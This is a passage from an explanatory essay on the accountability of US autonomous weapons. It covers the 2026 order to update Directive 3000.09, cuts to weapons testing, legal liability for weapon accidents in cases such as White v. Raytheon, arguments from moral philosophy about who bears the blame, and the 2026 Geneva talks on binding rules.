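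Under today's rules, therefore, most of the weapons in the known American accidents would not have needed the senior review. JDAMs and Tomahawks fly to places people have chosen, and Patriot in automatic mode fits the exemption for defending bases. The directive's testing rules would still have applied, and they address the actual faults more directly. For example, a requirement that operators can see a weapon's state is relevant to the confusion over "ready".

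Targeting software such as Maven presents a different gap because it recommends targets but doesn't fire at them. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software which selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. This would subject it to much closer review. Closer review might not have saved the school in Minab unless the reviewers had also tested the program with outdated intelligence, because the outdated label came from a separate database.

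### The 2026 order to update the directive

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days (by 3 September) and review it every year. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending and called for tighter definitions. No new version appears to be public as of early December, so the 2023 text is probably still in force. The Pentagon could have approved an update without publishing it. NDTV reported that it revised its targeting doctrine in April without public disclosure.

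The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), could support either a stricter directive or a looser one. It directs agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. It also requires military AI to be reliable, to keep working outside its intended conditions, and to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor and correct it. It gave officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI and calls for a plan that includes an AI test range. It does not specify whether the senior review should remain.

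Nguyen and Horowitz write in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that the memorandum leaves accountability with the military chain of command rather than outside regulators. That makes independent testing within the Pentagon more important, but the Pentagon has less capacity for it than before.

### Fewer testers and faster reviews

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 so that someone outside the armed services would judge whether the services had tested major weapons realistically. In operational tests, ordinary troops use the weapon in conditions close to combat. These tests are especially relevant to accidents with automated weapons, because many of them began with a person misunderstanding a machine. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff from 94 to 46 and ended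 its contractor support. He argued that some of its work was redundant and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year.

The cuts probably make faults more likely to reach troops, but there is no public evidence yet that they have caused an accident. Testers also depend on others to act on their findings, and the Army failed to act on the classification problem they found in Patriot.

Further changes could give the people who want the weapons more control over testing them. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* reported that on 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to build and supply autonomous systems. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reported that a Senate bill would create a similar command with its own authority over operational tests.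 Such a command would know its weapons well and could fix faults quickly, but it would also be evaluating equipment that it was under pressure to field.

Two days earlier, Hegseth had signed a memo to speed up the approval of weapons against drones. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, reported that officials who review these weapons must treat delay as an operational risk. The memo also aims to shorten cybersecurity approvals for tested systems from months to days or weeks. A joint task force will keep a shared store of hazard assessments and approved fixes for use in safety reviews. This could improve safety as well as speed, because each service would learn of faults the others had already found.

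*Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the corrected copy, dated 5 November, requires officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force. Completed legal reviews must also go through the task force's legal adviser. The reported instructions don't require a similar record of approvals that later lead to an accident. Reviewers therefore have to account for a refusal at once, but may never have to account for approving a dangerous weapon. Recording those approvals as well would give commanders a fairer picture of the risks.

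### Ten AI projects

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, a report by Congress's audit agency published on 14 October 2026, surveyed officials from ten Pentagon AI projects, some of which recognise targets automatically. Six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the project in operations. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*.

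The six reports of risk are not bad news in themselves, because every weapon has hazards and a team that has found none may not have looked. The uncertainty about monitoring is more worrying, because an army would rely on monitoring to notice that a recogniser had started to fail in new surroundings. But some of the projects were at an early stage, and most had taken at least initial steps to follow the principles. The ten projects are also too few to support a reliable estimate for the rest of the 378 reported across the department.

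The principles come from a memo and are not binding. The division that helps projects apply them had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, and a council for sharing advice did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). The Pentagon agreed to address the staffing and give the council a charter, but had done neither by 22 October, KJZZ reported.

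### Does slow approval cost more lives than it saves?

Hegseth argues that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". Some evidence supports this view. Better counter-drone defences might have saved the six American soldiers who died at Port Shuaiba. Safety fixes can also arrive too late, as the corrected Patriot software did at Dhahran.

Critics reply that testing is part of making a weapon work. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that the Pentagon should consider responsible AI "the same as operationally effective AI", because troops need to know where a system fails before they can rely on it. In September, three Democratic senators wrote that the push for adoption seemed to take priority over effective governance. The auditors argued that filling the vacant posts would help the Pentagon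 adopt AI faster.

Either argument can be right, depending on where the weapon will be used. Suppose a counter-drone gun would save two soldiers a month at exposed bases overseas, and a full safety review takes three months. The delay would lead to six deaths, so the review is worthwhile only if it prevents more than six accidental deaths. That may be unlikely at a remote base with few friendly aircraft. Near a civilian airport, where the gun might hit an airliner carrying 100 people, the review would save more than six lives on average if it reduced the chance of such a disaster by more than 6 percentage points. The delay would probably also lead to fewer deaths there, because bases at home face fewer armed attacks.

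The Pentagon can deploy a weapon sooner at some bases than at others, because the safety standard lets officials accept a risk for a particular version of a weapon in a particular test or deployment. They could send the gun to the exposed base early, with a person ordering every shot, and keep it away from the airport until the tests are complete.

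## Who answers for a death that nobody intended?

A weapon's malfunction seldom leads to a war crimes conviction, because war crimes depend on what a person intended or knew. A government may owe compensation even if nobody committed a crime, but most payments have been voluntary. American courts have dismissed the best-known lawsuits by victims' families, usually without deciding whether the weapon was faulty.

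### When an accident is a crime

A serious crime normally requires a forbidden act and a guilty state of mind (*mens rea*). Under the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), the accused must usually have meant to cause a death or known that it would follow "in the ordinary course of events". A commander might fire a missile knowing that it has a 2% chance of veering into an apartment block and killing residents. If that happens, the commander has probably not committed a crime under the statute, because the commander knew that residents might die, but not that they would.

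Some courts have accepted recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. In 2003 the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić and ruled that reckless attacks on civilians could count as wilful, but negligent ones could not. Under that standard, a court would ask whether the commander's target was important enough to justify a 2% risk. The United Nations mission on the Minab school strike may have been drawing a similar distinction when it called the American failure there more than negligence.

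The United States, Russia, Israel and Iran have not joined the International Criminal Court, so the court can try their soldiers only in limited circumstances, such as for crimes on a member's territory.

Killing one's own soldiers by mistake is seldom a war crime, because the rules on attacks mainly protect civilians. But national law can punish negligence. Taiwanese prosecutors charged three crew members of the *Chin Chiang* after its missile killed a fisherman in 2016. In 2023 an Iranian court convicted ten members of the armed forces over the shooting down of Flight 752 and gave the longest sentence to the missile system's commander.

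### What the law of war requires

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, requires care rather than perfect results. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. They must also choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm, and call off an attack if the target turns out to be civilian. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. If a fin jams on a well-maintained bomb and the bomb hits a house, the attacker has probably not broken this rule.

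The answer can change if the fault was already known. Suppose tests show that, in snow, a drone's recognition software mistakes one harmless vehicle in 100 for a tank. A commander who has read the results sends several drones that use this software to attack along a snowy road with 200 civilian vehicles on it. On average, the software will mistake two of them for tanks, and if the errors are independent, the chance of at least one mistake is about 87%.

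Waiting for better weather, or having a person confirm each target, would avoid most of this harm. Attacking without either precaution would probably breach Article 57, even though the commander wants no civilian to die. A death is also now likely rather than possible, which comes much closer to the knowledge the ICC requires.

*Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (2026), published by the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at West Point, argues that such a commander could be guilty under the doctrine of command responsibility, which punishes commanders who knew or should have known that their subordinates were likely to commit crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent them. The doctrine was made for human subordinates and, as the article concedes, fits machines badly. A prosecutor would probably do better to charge the commander directly with launching an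 indiscriminate attack.

Before a new weapon reaches the battlefield, Article 36 of the protocol requires the state that develops, buys or adopts it to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, reminded delegates in Geneva that these reviews are already a legal obligation. Reviewers consider how a state expects to use the weapon and do not have to foresee every breakdown. But the law forbids any weapon that nobody can direct at a specific military target, so a proper review of software trained to recognise targets must include its error rates in the places where the army plans to use it.

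The duty is hard to enforce because each state reviews its own weapons and need not publish the results, and no outside body checks the reviews. The United States and Israel have not ratified the protocol, though the United States reviews its weapons under its own rules.

### Payments without an admission

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even if no soldier is guilty of a crime. A claimant has to show that the act was the state's and that it broke an international obligation. The Lieber Institute article says that an autonomous weapon's unpredictable actions are difficult to attribute to a state. This seems wrong for weapons in military service, because soldiers launched them on the state's behalf. Proving that the state broke an obligation is harder, since a state that took every feasible precaution may not have broken any.

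Governments can avoid the question by paying *ex gratia*, meaning as a favour and without accepting liability. Iran sued the United States over Iran Air Flight 655 on 17 May 1989 at the International Court of Justice, the United Nations court for disputes between states. They settled in 1996, before the court ruled. The United States agreed to pay $61.8 million for the 248 Iranians among the 290 dead, at $300,000 for each victim who had earned a wage and $150,000 for each who had not. It did not admit legal liability, and Snopes' *Did the U.S. Navy Shoot Down an Iranian Passenger Jet in 1988* (2018) notes that it had never formally apologised.

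The settlement gave the families money that a court might have refused them. It also meant that no international court decided whether the crew of the *Vincennes* had done enough to identify the airliner. A ruling on that question could have guided later cases such as Flight 752.

A family's compensation also depends on who can press its claim. American forces in Iraq and Afghanistan usually paid up to about $2,500 for a civilian death, roughly a hundredth of the average payment per victim of Flight 655. Iraqi and Afghan families rarely had a government willing to take the United States to court.

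### Why families lose in American courts

Nobody can sue the US government without its consent. Congress consented to many negligence claims in the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 but excluded claims over wartime combat, injuries abroad and policy decisions. In *Feres v. United States* (1950), the Supreme Court also barred service members, and the families of those who die, from suing over injuries that arise from military service. The family of Nathan White, the Navy pilot killed by a Patriot missile in 2003, therefore could not sue the Army for the missile crew's mistakes.

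Families can try to sue the manufacturer instead, but the government-contractor defence often protects it. The Supreme Court set out this defence in 1988 in *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a case about a military helicopter's escape system. A contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government of any dangers that the contractor knew about and the government did not. The court reasoned that contractors would otherwise raise their prices to cover the cost of lawsuits over designs the government had approved.

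Lower courts extended this protection to combat. Relatives of people killed on Flight 655 sued the United States and suppliers of the Aegis system, but lost in the Ninth Circuit (*Koohi v. United States*, 1992). The court held that Congress did not want the fear of lawsuits to make the military too cautious in battle, and that suits against military suppliers could have the same effect. It also saw little sense in compensating a few victims of negligence when war harms so many innocent people. This last argument is weak, because a legal system that cannot compensate everyone may still have good reason to compensate some.

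A California court went further the next year in *Bentzlin v. Hughes Aircraft Co* (Letts, 1993). On 29 January 1991, during the Gulf War, a Maverick missile from an American A-10 aircraft hit a Marine vehicle and killed six Marines. Their families sued, claiming that a manufacturing defect had made the missile veer away from its intended target. If they were right, these six deaths belong in the narrow count of true malfunctions. The judge dismissed the suit before the families could gather evidence. He reasoned that in war, speed of production can matter more than perfect workmanship, and that the government can punish a careless supplier by ending its contracts or prosecuting it.

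But a manufacturing defect departs from what the government ordered, so the reasoning in *Boyle* fits it poorly. A recent ruling strengthens this objection. Winston Hencely, a soldier injured in a 2016 suicide bombing at an American base in Afghanistan, sued the contractor Fluor, which had employed the bomber. On 22 April 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court let the suit proceed by six votes to three, according to Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling*. The court held that the combat exception shields a contractor only if its conduct "can fairly be treated as the military's own". A family like those in *Bentzlin* could now argue that the Marine Corps and the Air Force never decided to use a badly made missile. The ruling helps families less when the fault is in a design that the military approved.

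### White v. Raytheon

White's widow, Akiko Ohata White, sued Raytheon, the maker of Patriot, on behalf of the estate and the couple's three children. The family alleged that a malfunction had caused the shootdown, that Patriot misidentified friendly aircraft "with alarming frequency", and that Raytheon knew this.

Raytheon first argued that the Army's decision to deploy Patriot in Iraq was a political question, meaning one that courts leave to the president and Congress. Courts have dismissed other lawsuits over military accidents on this ground. In 1992 the crew of the American aircraft carrier *Saratoga* fired two live missiles during what should have been a simulated attack, and one killed five sailors on the Turkish destroyer *Muavenet*. An appeals court later dismissed the Turkish sailors' lawsuit. But the judge in the Patriot case rejected the argument in December 2007, and the two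 sides began to gather evidence.

The family wanted to question three current or former Army officers who reportedly had first-hand knowledge of the shootdown. In September 2008 Army Secretary Pete Geren invoked the state-secrets privilege, which lets the government withhold evidence if there is a reasonable danger that disclosure would harm national security. He applied it to technical details of Patriot, including its identification friend-or-foe (IFF) system and classification software, and to the battery's rules of engagement and orders.

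Judge Stearns dismissed *White v. Raytheon Company* on 17 December 2008 (Stearns, 2008). He accepted that the family could make an initial case from public information, but found "no practical means" for Raytheon to defend itself fairly without revealing secrets. For example, the company needed Patriot's specifications to show that it had built what the Army ordered. The court therefore never decided whether Patriot had malfunctioned or Raytheon was at fault.

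The privilege can also stop a family from proving its case. In 1991 an appeals court dismissed a suit against the makers of a missile defence system that had failed to protect a Navy frigate. Winter wrote that secrecy prevented the claimant from making even an initial case. According to the Congressional Research Service, courts disagree about how far the privilege should go, and some exclude only the secret evidence and let the rest of a case continue.

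Such claims deserve close examination. The Supreme Court's leading decision on the privilege, *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), concerned a B-29 bomber that crashed in Georgia in 1948. The widows of three civilians on board asked for the accident report, and the Air Force refused because the aircraft had been testing secret equipment. The report, made public decades later, described maintenance failures but revealed little about the equipment. *Reynolds* does not show that the claim over Patriot was false, and the judge in the Patriot case read a classified statement before accepting it. But the government was protecting information about an accident involving its own crew.

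Raytheon also argued that the Army had known about Patriot's identification problems and deployed it anyway. The Arizona Daily Star reported that Raytheon supported this with a statement from one of its executives, a former officer who had been at the centre of the Army's air-defence operations. A contractor does not need to warn the Army of a danger it already knows about, so this argument makes the *Boyle* defence easier to prove. The *Feres* rule meanwhile prevents the family from suing the Army for accepting the danger, so the family may be unable to hold either the contractor or the Army liable.

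### Can anyone fairly take the blame?

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that a war can be just only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. He considered who might be responsible when a highly autonomous weapon causes a death: the designers, the commander or the machine itself. The designers may have warned of the weapon's limits, and they cannot control what it does after it starts to learn and choose for itself. The commander did not choose the target. The machine chose it, but punishing a machine would be meaningless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concluded that nobody can fairly be blamed, so using such weapons is wrong.

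The argument depends on how much the machine itself decides. Sparrow had in mind future weapons that would learn from experience and act for reasons of their own. No weapon in the known accidents fits that description. People wrote the rule that classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, and other people decided to go to war without fixing it.

*Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry on autonomous weapons, gives the usual reply that the person who decided to use the weapon is a better candidate for blame than a tool. The entry accepts that this can seem unfair when the machine does something unpredictable. But people can be responsible for taking a risk even if they didn't choose the outcome. A commander who releases a poorly tested drone over a busy market is to blame for doing so, whichever stall it hits.

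Sometimes an autonomous weapon will kill the wrong person even though everyone took proper care. Sparrow is right that nobody deserves blame for such a death. The same is true when a fin jams on a well-made guided bomb, yet few people think this makes all guided bombs immoral. Sparrow could answer that a jammed fin is bad luck, whereas an autonomous weapon chooses its victim. That distinction might matter for a machine with something like a mind, but when an image recogniser labels a harvester as a tank, the error seems closer to a jammed fin.

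Blame is also difficult to divide among many people. *Human Responsibility Retained* (Lieber Institute, 2026) explains that the United States maintains that accountability stays with commanders, operators and those who design or approve a weapon. That position rules out blaming the machine, but it does not specify who answers for what. At Minab, the analysts, the planners and the leaders who cut the civilian-harm staff could each honestly say that someone else might have prevented the strike.

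The anthropologist Madeleine Elish thinks that blame in such cases tends to fall on the nearest operator. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compared that person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, because blaming a person with limited control protects the technology and its makers. Her examples include Three Mile Island and Air France 447, where official accounts stressed the operators' errors even though confusing controls had contributed to them.

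Raytheon's defence partly follows this pattern. The company blamed the Patriot tactical director for not checking the target's data and not ordering the missile to destroy itself in flight. It also suggested that White might not have switched on his IFF. But it blamed the Army itself too, for poor training, an untried arrangement of the batteries, and not linking the batteries to a radar aircraft that was correctly tracking White's jet as friendly. These arguments served Raytheon's interests, and no court tested them.

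Elish's account fits the 2014 strike in Zabul better than the Tornado shootdown. After Zabul, the controller had to leave special operations while the targeting pod stayed unchanged, whereas US Central Command cleared the Patriot crew of negligence. An operator who takes the blame may still be at fault. The Taiwanese crew, for example, broke posted safety rules, even though the console made their mistake easier to make. Elish's idea gives investigators a reason to examine the design and the training before they blame the operator.

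### Paying without proof of fault

In *War Torts: Accountability for Autonomous Weapons* (2016), the American law professor Rebecca Crootof argued that an autonomous weapon could do something that would be a serious violation of the law of war without any person having acted wilfully. Criminal courts would then have nobody to convict, but the state could still pay compensation, the remedy for a tort, or civil wrong. In 2022 she widened the proposal so that states would pay for civilian harm in war even when their attacks were lawful. A family would have to show that the state's weapon caused the death, but not that anyone was careless.

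States have accepted a similar rule for spacecraft. Under a 1972 treaty, a country that launches a satellite is liable for any damage the satellite does on the ground, and the claimant doesn't have to prove fault. When the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed compensation and the Soviet Union eventually paid C$3 million.

Such a rule could also encourage safer designs. Suppose a better fuze adds $20 to the cost of each of a million drones, or $20 million in total, and prevents 100 civilian deaths. If compensation is $250,000 per death, the state would save $25 million, more than the fuzes cost. At $2,500 per death, it would save only $250,000. A government should care about the deaths in either case, but a ministry with a tight budget may be more willing to buy the better fuze if it saves money.

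A rich state might treat compensation as a fee for careless attacks. Because Crootof's proposal would leave criminal law in place for such attacks, this risk is mainly a reason to keep the payments high and investigate anyway. Enforcement is a bigger problem. States are generally immune from lawsuits in other countries' courts, and a family may be unable to show whose drone hit its house. The armed forces most likely to owe money would also have to agree to pay it. The proposal protects only civilians, so it would not help the families of Nathan White or the two soldiers in Gaza.

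### The Geneva talks

The Red Cross wants new rules that would apply before anyone dies. ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) proposes a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people directly. The proposal would also limit the types of target that other autonomous weapons could attack, and where, for how long and at what scale an army could use them. According to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026), the proposal treats a weapon as unpredictable if its design or the way it is used leaves its operator unable to predict the outcome of using force.

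The case for the ban is that people cannot take proper precautions with a weapon if they don't know what it will hit. This is persuasive for a drone that searches a whole city using recognition software nobody has tested there. But every weapon is somewhat unpredictable, and the proposal does not set an acceptable error rate. The Red Cross also cites the ban on blinding laser weapons, which states adopted in 1995 before such weapons had spread. Autonomous weapons will probably be harder to restrict because armies already use them and value them highly.

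The United States argues that existing law already requires human judgement, and that no single standard of control would suit every weapon. A counter-drone gun under heavy attack, for instance, may need less human input than a loitering munition over a city. In March 2026, according to the Lieber Institute, US delegates rejected the phrase "human control" and suggested "good faith human judgement and care" instead.

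Russia also opposes binding rules. Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026) reports that Russia accepts human responsibility but thinks each state should choose its own methods of control. The methods it lists include realistic tests, limits on targets, area and time, and a way to switch the weapon off. These are close to the limits the Red Cross wants, so much of the dispute is about whether they should be compulsory. Relying on existing law is weak because each state would judge its own compliance, mostly in secret. The article adds that Russian forces in Ukraine have used drones to attack civilians deliberately, which makes Russia's assurances hard to accept. Those attacks also show the limits of any new rule, since existing law already forbids them.

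The experts' final text of September 2026 affirmed that complying with the law requires human judgement and control. But Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability were removed after objections from countries including Russia and the United States. Without traceability, a family or a court may lack the records to establish who was at fault for an accident. In August, the United Nations and the ICRC had jointly warned that responsibility for errors was becoming harder to establish.

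Before the November conference, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on a binding agreement. About 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, Khaama Press reported, citing Reuters. The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a decision (Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, 2026).

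On 21 November the conference agreed to spend two more years drafting an instrument. Some delegations rejected the word "negotiate", so the members settled on "develop" instead, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The experts will also recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding, Anews reported. The compromise keeps the major military powers in the talks, but any of them can still block a binding result in 2028.

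Supporters of a treaty could negotiate among themselves outside the convention, which Russia has called "counterproductive". Countries that wanted to ban anti-personnel mines did this in the 1990s, and more than 160 countries joined the resulting treaty. The United States, Russia and China never joined, and in 2025 several of Russia's neighbours began to withdraw.
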